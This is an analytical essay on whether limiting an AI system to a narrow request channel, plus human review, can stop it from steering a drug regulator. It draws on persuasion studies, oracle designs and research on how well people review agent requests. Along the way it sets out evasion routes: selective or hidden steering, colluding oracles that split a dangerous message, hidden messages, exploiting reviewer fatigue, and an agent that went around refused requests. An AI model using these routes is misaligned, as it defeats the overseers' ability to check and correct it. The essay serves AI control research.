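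Slowing the AI down cut its text by more than 80% but its persuasive effect by only about 30%. A full-speed conversation contained about 6.5 AI replies of 294 words each, or 1,900 words in total, and a slowed one contained about 6.4 replies of 55 words, or 350. A much tighter limit might reduce persuasion further, but the experiment didn't include one. It also changed reply length and delay together, so the results don't show whether a designer should make a system write less or make it wait.

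A limit on each reply also doesn't limit the whole conversation. People exchanged about 6.4 messages with the slowed AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters, so the AI still wrote more in total. A request channel would also need a cap on the total amount the AI writes.

### Facts and evidence

Hackenburg and colleagues think more text is more persuasive because it contains more factual claims. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the AI slowed down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them fell.

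Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, supports this conclusion. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and additional training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, and training a model with ten times the computing power would add only about 1.6 points. A system could therefore become much more persuasive without becoming much larger or knowing anything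 about the reviewer.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. If that is right, allowing a system to report only checked results would reduce how much it could say, as well as preventing lies. The system could still choose the 12 most favourable results out of 50.

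Other evidence weakens the case that using facts makes AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in conversations about immigration and the minimum wage, with 19,145 participants. Telling a model to use facts made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, were the most persuasive. These last two findings are correlations, and a model may urge action mainly when someone already seems to agree.

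Given this disagreement, counting a report's claims may be a way to judge its persuasive power for one model but not for another. Limiting the amount of text has better support, because the throughput experiment directly changed how much text there was.

Chen and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Claude was generally the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least, with models from OpenAI and Google in between. On immigration, the four models in their first experiment raised the share of people supporting the policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the conversations typically ran to seven turns, so the AI had much more time to persuade people.

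### Agents with hidden incentives

The models in these political experiments argued openly for a position. A system that steers people would more likely present itself as a neutral helper.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some people discussed their decisions with an AI that tried to help them, and others with one secretly instructed to promote a harmful option. In the purchase decisions, people moved towards a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative AI. With the helpful AI, the figure was 28% according to the results section, but 36% according to the abstract. In the personal conflicts, the figures were 42% with the manipulative AI and 13% with the helpful one.

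An AI given only a hidden aim swayed people's choices about as much as one that also had a list of established psychological tactics. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative AI still described it as helpful. But the choices were hypothetical and the AI could invent facts, so the experiment is weak evidence about a system that has to report results honestly.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants each pick an e-book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". People picked a sponsored book 22% of the time when a search engine ranked those books near the top, 27% when a chatbot merely listed them first, and 61% when the chatbot actively promoted them. Putting an option at the top of a list therefore had far less effect than arguing for it, which is mildly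 reassuring about a system that can choose only the order of its findings.

When the chatbot was instructed to hide its promotion, people chose a sponsored book 41% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. That effect was about half as large as it was without concealment. Concealment also made the promotion very hard to notice, since only 15% of these people reported any bias. Alert reviewers might force a system to steer more gently, but they would then have more trouble catching it.

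Searching reports for manipulative language may not help much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who either discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The results also differed between topics and between countries, so these figures may not apply to a drug regulator.

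### From political opinions to a drug trial

Most of these experiments concerned political opinions, which have no correct answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* instead used quiz questions with two possible answers and a payment for getting them right. People chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for in 89% of cases when that answer was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For paid human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. Some people would have picked the wrong answer anyway, so 46% overstates the influence. People seem harder to mislead when they already know something about the question, but a regulator who has asked for a trial of a new drug doesn't yet know whether it works.

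A strict request channel would also carry reports instead of conversations. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a single 200-word message from an AI. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, so the message alone had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. Forbidding back-and-forth would help, but reviewers could no longer ask what a result means, and letting them ask would start turning the channel back into a conversation.

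Suppose, for illustration, that persuasion moved the regulator's confidence in a drug by as many points as it moved political attitudes. The approval threshold is 50%, so the slowed AI's 9.7 points would get a drug approved if confidence started at 41%, but not if it started at 20%. At full speed, the AI in the same experiment could get a drug approved from a starting confidence of about 37%. Persuasion, like favourable wording, would add to whatever the system had gained by choosing the trials.

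Persuasion wears off over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring for a drug approval than for a political opinion, because the approval stays in force after the regulator's enthusiasm fades. A waiting period between the report and the decision might help, but in the 19-model study about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and a regulator who reread the report before deciding might be persuaded again.

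### Do warnings help?

Unlike the participants in most of these studies, a reviewer can know from the start that the system may be trying to steer them. Two recent experiments suggest that knowing this helps a lot.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally.

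In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. A label saying the content came from AI made almost no difference, with attitudes shifting by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. When the label also described the chatbot's aim and instructions, attitudes shifted by only 6.3 points.

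Orchinik and Rand also found that the general warning worked about as well as one that added which way the AI would argue. This is especially useful for a request channel, because its designers might not know the system's aim. Reviewers could benefit from being suspicious even without knowing that aim.

In the bookshop experiment, by contrast, a warning seemed to make little difference. In one version, Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored. People still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing at random would give 20%, so on these estimates the warning removed at most about a seventh of the effect.

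The difference may come from what people had to lose. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and shoppers had little reason to resist. In the political experiments, many people already had an opinion to defend. A drug regulator, like the shoppers, has no fixed opinion to defend when a new drug arrives, but a mistake would have far worse consequences for the regulator than a disappointing book has for a shopper.

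I expect warnings to help reviewers, though probably by less than half over a long period. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly. A warning could also make reviewers doubt accurate reports, and neither political experiment tested whether people became better at telling good advice from bad. No one tested a warning together with a slower AI. If the two worked independently, using both would reduce the 9.7-point shift to about 5 points.

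### Are experts harder to mislead?

Knowing more about an issue gave people some protection in the political experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 7.0 points more persuasive than human persuaders among people who knew relatively little about an issue, and 5.4 points more persuasive among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public. Better evidence about professionals comes from medicine, where several studies have given doctors wrong advice and measured how often they followed it.

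*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but half the doctors were given recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared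 with 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the effect was still large.

The strongest argument for giving experts this kind of help is that it often improves their decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

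The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice when no source seemed to support it. In cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the second group of cases may have been harder. But a system trying to mislead an expert would have good reason to look for genuine sources that seem to support its conclusion, and reading those sources wouldn't be enough to protect the expert.

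None of these medical systems was trying to persuade anyone. Their errors were accidental or planted by researchers, whereas a steering system could mislead only in the cases that affected its goal and be accurate everywhere else. The medical results might therefore underestimate the danger. They might also overestimate it, because a regulator has months to decide and can ask colleagues, while the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases.

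Independent advice does seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians considered six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. A regulator could similarly have other models check a request-channel system's reports. This would help less if those models shared the system's blind spots, or if the system could predict which misleading reports they would rate as accurate.

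## How much influence fits through a narrow channel?

Even the slowed AI in the throughput experiment wrote about 350 words per conversation. A designer could go much further and stop the system from writing anything of its own. This would reduce its bandwidth, the amount of information (measured in bits) that a channel can carry in a given time. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per letter, so 350 words carry around 2,000 bits, while a "yes" or "no" carries at most one.

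Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered such a limit in *Thinking inside the box*. An oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can't flatter anyone, tell a story or make a promise, so it would need far longer to manipulate people. If the three answers are equally likely, each carries about 1.6 bits, so the oracle would have to answer more than 1,200 questions to send as much as the slowed AI sent in one conversation.

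They also saw a weakness in it. An oracle could push human development in one direction by answering "undetermined" to many chosen questions. Say a research council asks whether each of 20 lines of drug research is worth pursuing, and the oracle knows all 20 answers. It can answer each question truthfully or say "undetermined", which allows about a million patterns of replies without a false "yes" or "no". The council would probably fund the lines that got a clear "yes" and drop many of the uncertain ones, and it would be hard to prove that the oracle had known the answers it withheld. A system with a request channel could do much the same by never asking for trials in a field it wanted people to neglect.

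The rule also depends on what people ask. Someone who wanted a computer program from the oracle could ask whether its first bit is a 1, then ask about the second, and so on. A one-kilobyte program has about 8,000 bits, so at one question a minute for eight hours a day, they would have the whole program in 17 days. They might then run it without understanding it.

### Bits per request

A request channel can use the same idea with a menu. The regulator's staff might list 32 permitted trials, measurements and record searches, and let the system send only the number of the one it wants. Choosing one of 32 items takes five bits, because 2^5 is 32. Ten requests carry 50 bits, so there are 2^50 possible sequences, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The staff can examine all 32 items in an afternoon, but examining every sequence at one per second would take about 36 million years.

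Humans could reduce the number of possible selections to about 65 million, or 26 bits, by making the system name ten different requests at once and then carrying them out in an order the humans choose. The system also couldn't stop as soon as the evidence looked favourable, because it would have to choose every request before seeing any results. But this would prevent tests from building on earlier ones, as they do in most research.

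These counts assume that the system sends only the number of a menu item, but a very capable system might find a way to hide further messages in output that looks plain.

The number of bits limits how precisely a system can specify an outcome. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* summarises the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's general form of this limit: the information available limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform. With five bits, the system can pick one of 32 trials, but it can't also set the dose, the patients' ages and the rule for counting a success. It needed to control details like these to design the trial chosen to get approval. If the staff offer only well-designed trials, the system can't pick that one.

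The protection depends on who writes the list of trials. If the system drafts all 32 itself, at 1,000 words each, it sends well over 100,000 bits before it makes its first five-bit choice.

### Precision and stakes

A lot can depend on a system's choice even if the system can't specify the outcome precisely. The regulator's verdict is only one bit, yet it leads to complicated changes in factories, prescriptions and insurance rules. People supply the details of those changes, because they already know what to do after either answer.

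| What the system chooses | Options | Bits | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the regulator approves the drug | 2 | 1 | The treatment of everyone with the disease |
| Which of 32 trials to run | 32 | 5 | Several weeks of treatment for 400 people |
| The order in which a report lists ten findings | 3,628,800 | 22 | Probably very little |

Counting bits also understates the influence a system gains by choosing when to stop. If the system may make up to ten requests instead of exactly ten, the number of possible sequences rises by about 3%, which adds less than a twentieth of a bit. Yet in Brocas and Carrillo's model, control over when to stop was enough to double approvals. A designer who ranked the system's freedoms by bits would treat this one as negligible.

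A narrow channel is therefore good protection against anything that needs detail, such as a blueprint for a dangerous machine or a long argument aimed at one reader. It does much less to stop a system from swaying a large decision that people have already prepared. To prevent that, people would have to limit what depends on each answer as well as its length, for instance by approving a drug for 1,000 patients before approving it for everyone.

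### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned the idea of restricted answers into a design. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release would give it the highest possible reward. An oracle that could output anything would always choose an output that led to its release. A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, so the dangerous output isn't available to it.

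In the extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If people want more general answers, they could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones. This estimate looks like the weakest part of the design, since nobody knows how short a harmful message could be. A short list still helps. If one possible answer in 10,000 were harmful and people couldn't recognise it, a random list of 32 answers would include a harmful one about 0.3% of the time, while a list of a million would include about 100 harmful ones.

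"Safe" here means that an answer won't lead to the oracle's release. By that standard both "approve" and "reject" are safe answers about a drug, although one of them is wrong. To get the right one, the design relies on the reward. If the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week, the reward could be

R = (n − r) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank of the named company at the end of the week. With 32 companies, naming the best one earns 1, naming the second best earns 30/31, and naming the worst earns nothing.

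The oracle has to maximize this reward on each question separately. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. It might also accept a lower reward on one question to make later ones easier. A drug system that did this could request a mediocre trial because the trial would get doctors used to prescribing the drug.

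The rule seriously hinders research, because some experiments are worth doing only for the sake of later ones. The strongest human experts in TasteVal started by measuring chance variation, which gained them nothing at the time. A system rewarded separately for each request would have little reason to start that way.

Some answers are also hard to score. If an oracle picks the most promising project from a list and people fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People may judge the difference subjectively, and a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they are looking for without being told.

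For a menu of requests, this would mean running a randomly chosen trial alongside each one the system chose. That would roughly double the cost, but it would also give the regulator some evidence that the system had no part in selecting. However, the oracle is rewarded for impressing the judges at the time of the comparison, so it would favour a project that looks good after a year over one that shows its value only after ten.

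### Safe answers that combine unsafely

Suppose people are confident that no five-bit message can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle would choose from 32 messages they consider safe, and together the two messages could give any of the 1,024 answers.

Splitting a question between two oracles works if people can check the first half of the answer before they run the second oracle. They score the first oracle, shut it down, and only then start the second. If they can't judge the first half until they have both, the oracles can collude. Each sends half of a dangerous message, people read the whole, and both oracles get the large reward for release. Neither half has to look suspicious. The oracles might not need to communicate, since copies of one system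 might each be able to predict what the other would send. A single oracle whose reward covers both questions could also split a dangerous message between its two answers.

This is a counterexample to the fourth premise of the argument for request channels, that a series of requests is acceptable if each one is. The remedy is to ask questions that divide into parts and to verify each part independently before moving on.

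Some practical questions can be split into parts that can be checked separately. To find one contaminated sample among 1,024, a laboratory could mix the samples into 32 batches of 32 and ask the first oracle which batch is contaminated. One test of that batch shows whether the answer is right, and the second oracle then picks out the sample. Choosing among 32 doses and 32 schedules for a new drug also involves 1,024 combinations, but nobody can tell whether a dose is right without knowing how often patients will take it. Many requests for trials are more like the drug example.

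### Answers that stay right when people hear them

People always see a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, and seeing it can change which answer is correct. The safest questions are those where seeing the answer can't change the correct one, such as which sample is contaminated.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also accept a wider class of questions, which they call "top answer preserving". The oracle can stay silent by choosing a blank answer from its list. A question preserves the top answer if the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent also scores best when people hear it. In symbols, where R(o) is the reward for answer o, the same o must maximise both E[R(o) | silence] and E[R(o)]. On such questions, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only when nobody reads its output.

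An example shows how a question can fail. An oracle names one of three companies and is rewarded according to how much that company's share price rises over the following week. Investors buy shares in whichever company it names. The third company is so small that a few extra buyers raise its price sharply.

| Company | Rise if the oracle stays silent | Rise if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| First large company | 6% | 7% |
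| Second large company | 4% | 5% |
| Small company | 1% | 11% |

With only the two large companies on the list, the oracle's announcement moves prices but doesn't change the best answer, which is the first company. Once the small company is added, the oracle does best by naming the share that would otherwise have risen least. Investors would see an 11% rise and conclude that the oracle was an excellent forecaster, although it would have caused the rise with an answer containing about 1.6 bits of information.

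The test works better for forecasts than for requests. Whether a drug works depends mostly on its chemistry, which an announcement can't change, although it may change how patients say they feel. Asking whether the drug will become the standard treatment is riskier, because doctors may prescribe it because of the answer. If the regulator asks which trial to run next, there is no silent case to compare with, since a trial that nobody runs has no result.

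### How much a system can learn from a little data

An AI usually receives far more information through a request channel than it sends. A five-bit request for a trial of 400 patients might bring back a page of notes on each patient. At 1,300 characters a page, the notes would take up about 4.2 million bits of ordinary computer storage.

The information a system receives also limits what it can control. Suppose a door is equally likely to be open or shut, and a machine can only reverse its position. If the machine can't see the door, reversing it leaves the odds unchanged. With one bit of information about whether the door is open, the machine can make sure that it ends up shut. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that, in general, each bit a controller gathers about a system can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the controller could remove without looking.

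The longer control has to last, the more information it takes. According to *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026), a controller needs information at least as fast as the system would become more disordered if the control stopped. This result concerns physical systems, such as particles and swimming microbes, so applying it to a regulator is only an analogy. The analogy suggests that restricting incoming data would hamper an AI trying to manage bread prices for years more than one trying to get a single drug approved.

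Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines how far a clever mind might get with very little data. The people of Earth, who are much smarter than people today, stand in for the boxed AI. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after a month and a half they have sent a grid of 4.2 million bits, about as much as the notes from the 400 patients. More grids follow at ten-year intervals. Scientists work out that the grids are pictures of moving objects in a universe with different physics, and later that the senders are slow and not very intelligent.

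Humanity hides its intelligence. People learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to grant internet access in what the aliens experience as thirty minutes. They then get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that came in the mail, which produces the first of several generations of tiny machines. The aliens lose control three of their days after the conversation began, or half a billion years later for the people.

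The alien with the vials is in much the same position as a technician who fulfils a request. The errand looks harmless, and the people who planned it can't physically act in that universe until someone carries it out for them. The story also suggests that a delay between messages limits how much a system can send but gives a fast system longer to choose each message. However, Yudkowsky could give the story any ending he liked, and a mind that thinks some 60 billion times faster than its guards is an extreme case.

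He attached a claim about the real world to it, arguing that an ideal reasoner watching through a webcam as an apple fell would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. He accepted that there is a theoretical limit, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But 20 bits are enough to single out one possibility in a million, and 40 bits one in a trillion, so the limit hardly constrains a system with millions of bits to work from.

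The computational physicist titotal objected in 2023 that the data limit what anyone can infer, however able the reasoner is. The first few frames of a video rule out a great many possible worlds, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More data doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but the force is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. They don't visibly move towards each other, so the video would seem to be evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract. The apples would also appear to fall if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. titotal showed readers pictures of an apple and some grass, and later revealed that both were computer graphics, made without any law of gravitation.

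Physicists had to build special equipment to measure the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects. Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, enclosed to keep out the wind. titotal concluded that a very capable AI could repeat the history of physics much faster than people did, but would still need to do the experiments.

This seems right about a system that can only use the data it happens to see, though titotal conceded that no real system would have as little data as two or three frames. It is less reassuring about a request channel, which exists so that the system can ask for the experiments it lacks. If the system may write its requests freely, it can describe Cavendish's apparatus and wait for someone to build it. If it could only choose from a fixed menu of 32 drug trials, it could not get most such knowledge. It would still learn something about its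 reviewers, because each approval or refusal can carry up to one bit about what they will accept. A reviewer who explains each refusal in writing gives it much more.

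## Can people review requests and results well enough?

Restricting what a system may send makes each message easier to check, but people still have to check it. The third premise of the argument for request channels was that people can judge each request and each result. To do that, reviewers need enough time to read each one and the ability to notice when something is wrong with it.

### How much people can read

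Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements made over most of a century of how fast people take in and use information. They estimate that people read English at 28 to 45 bits per second. At their figures of about one bit per character and five characters per word, this is roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. Comprehension suffers above that speed, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a survey of research on language and perception.

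At 340 words a minute, a reviewer who read for eight hours without a pause would get through about 163,000 words. The reviewer could read the notes from the trial with 400 patients, at a page each, in about five hours. But if a system sent 3,200 requests a day, each 1,000 words long, the same reviewer could read only about 5% of them.

Zheng and Meister are better known for their lower estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is about ten bits per second at about one bit per character. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. A memory champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, which is about five bits per second.

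These figures count only choices that affect the result of the task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the typist's rate (Jiang 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. This is a good objection to a claim about the whole brain, but it hardly helps a reviewer, because reading a trial proposal is deliberate thought.

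Brain implants may not help much either. Neuralink, which makes them, hopes a faster link between people and machines will lead to a symbiosis with AI. Jiang argues that an implant can bypass slow fingers but can't make a person decide much faster, although nobody has measured how fast plans form in the head.

A request channel makes review easier because people have to fulfil every request, so a system can't run trials faster than hospitals can. A regulator who receives four trial proposals a year can read every word of them. Reviewers have a harder time keeping up with record searches, small measurements and reports, since a system can write many reports about a single trial.

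Suppose reviewers read 5% of requests, chosen at random, and a plan to steer the regulator needs ten requests. The chance that they see at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The one request that reviewers see may be to measure a symptom after four weeks instead of twelve, which looks harmless. They would probably need to see several parts of a plan together to recognise it. The chance that they see at least two parts is about 9%, and the chance that they see at least three is about 1%. They would have to read about 45% of all requests to have an even chance of seeing half of the plan.

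Reviewers could do better by sampling whole projects. If they chose 5% of projects at random and read every request in them, they would do about the same amount of reading. They would come across the plan only 5% of the time, but they would then see all ten requests. This works best if people decide which requests belong to the same project, because an AI that did the sorting could spread its plan over several projects.

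### What reviewers miss

A reviewer can read a request and still miss a problem, as happened with the radiologists and physicians who followed wrong advice. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, now provide evidence on a much larger scale. Many of them ask the user's permission before they run a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

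Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

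The company ran this study itself, and the study supports a product that replaces human approval with the automated check. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing in a disaster. People guarding their own work might be more careful. But the dangerous command was much easier to spot than a trial designed to favour a drug.

Suppose reviewers read 5% of requests and object to 13.6% of the bad ones they read. If each of the plan's ten requests were as plainly wrong as the testers' command, there would be about a 7% chance that anyone would object to at least one. If reviewers read every request with the same alertness, the chance would be about 77%. Reading more requests therefore helps a great deal when each request can reveal the plan by itself, but much less when none can.

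Reviewers can do much better than the paid testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant tried 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another left the decisions to a model, and a third wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

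The people with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them during the day. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

Yan's participants still blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, 60% compared with 13.6%. They saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long run of routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but rare problems are probably harder to catch, which would help a system that steered only once in a hundred requests avoid detection.

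People may also review requests better when the effects are explained in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, the request "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. A regulator would have much the same difficulty judging a trial request that gives the design but not the error rates.

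Refusing a request doesn't always stop an AI from pursuing the same end, either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Similarly, if the regulator refused a system's trial, the system could ask for the same data in smaller pieces.

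### What a high approval rate proves

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random approves only 97%, which looks stricter, but will miss all ten bad requests about three times out of four.

So the 97% figure for Claude Code is consistent with excellent review if nearly all the commands are safe. Only the planted command showed that review was poor, at least among the paid testers. Managers of a request channel could run the same kind of test by planting a few flawed trial designs among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would measure attention to known flaws, but a capable system might find flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

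A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, over about seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Most other reviews were comments, and few were demands for changes. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

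The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents were reliable. The agents also received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. Three findings suggest that reviewers became less careful. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. People who became more approving also tended to comment less. Among people who had reviewed code from several agents, approval rose similarly for three different agents. These findings don't rule out better code, because all three agents could have improved at once.

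People who check individual steps less can also pay closer attention elsewhere. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many of those plans because of taste rather than because they noticed a danger. Even so, a regulator would probably do well to ask for the whole programme of trials at the start and check whether each later request departs from it.

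### Choosing what to check

Reviewers who can't check everything have to decide what to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies this problem with a speaker who knows several facts and a listener who can verify only one. The speaker always wants the listener to say yes, and can make any claim about the facts. The listener wants to say yes only when the facts justify it, and chooses a decision rule in advance.

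One of their examples fits the drug case well. A trial ran at three hospitals, and the drug deserves approval if the results hold up in at least two of them. The system has analysed all three sets of data, and its goal is approval whatever they show. The regulator has time to repeat the analysis for only one hospital. Each hospital's result is equally likely to hold up or fail, independently of the others, so four of the eight equally likely combinations justify approval.

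The regulator would do better to ignore the system than to take the obvious approach of letting it present its best hospital and approving the drug if that result holds up. Under that approach, the system can get approval whenever at least one hospital is good. Exactly one hospital is good in three of the eight combinations, so the regulator gives the wrong verdict 37.5% of the time. A regulator who always checked the first hospital, and approved the drug if its result held up, would be wrong in only two combinations, or 25% of the time.

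Under the best rule, the system must name two hospitals whose results it claims are sound, and the regulator tosses a coin to choose which one to check. If the drug deserves approval, the system can name two hospitals with sound results, and the drug always passes. If only one hospital has sound results, the system must also name one that doesn't, and the check exposes this half the time. If no hospital has sound results, the drug always fails.

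| Rule for approving the drug | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital that the system presents is good | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| The first hospital is good, whatever the system claims | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| The system can show that the first or the second hospital is good | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| The system names two good hospitals and survives a random check of one | 18.75% | 0% | 18.75% |

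No rule can do better than the last one. Suppose one good drug works at hospitals A and B, while two weak drugs work at only one hospital each, one at A and the other at B. The system can make the same claim about all three. If the regulator checks A, the weak drug that works there passes. If the regulator checks B, the other weak drug passes. Rejecting the claim without a check would reject the good drug. The chances of a wrong verdict on these three drugs therefore add up to at least 1. The same holds for the pairs A and C, and B and C. Each weak drug belongs to two of these groups, so the total across all eight combinations is at least 1.5, which is an average of 1.5/8, or 18.75%.

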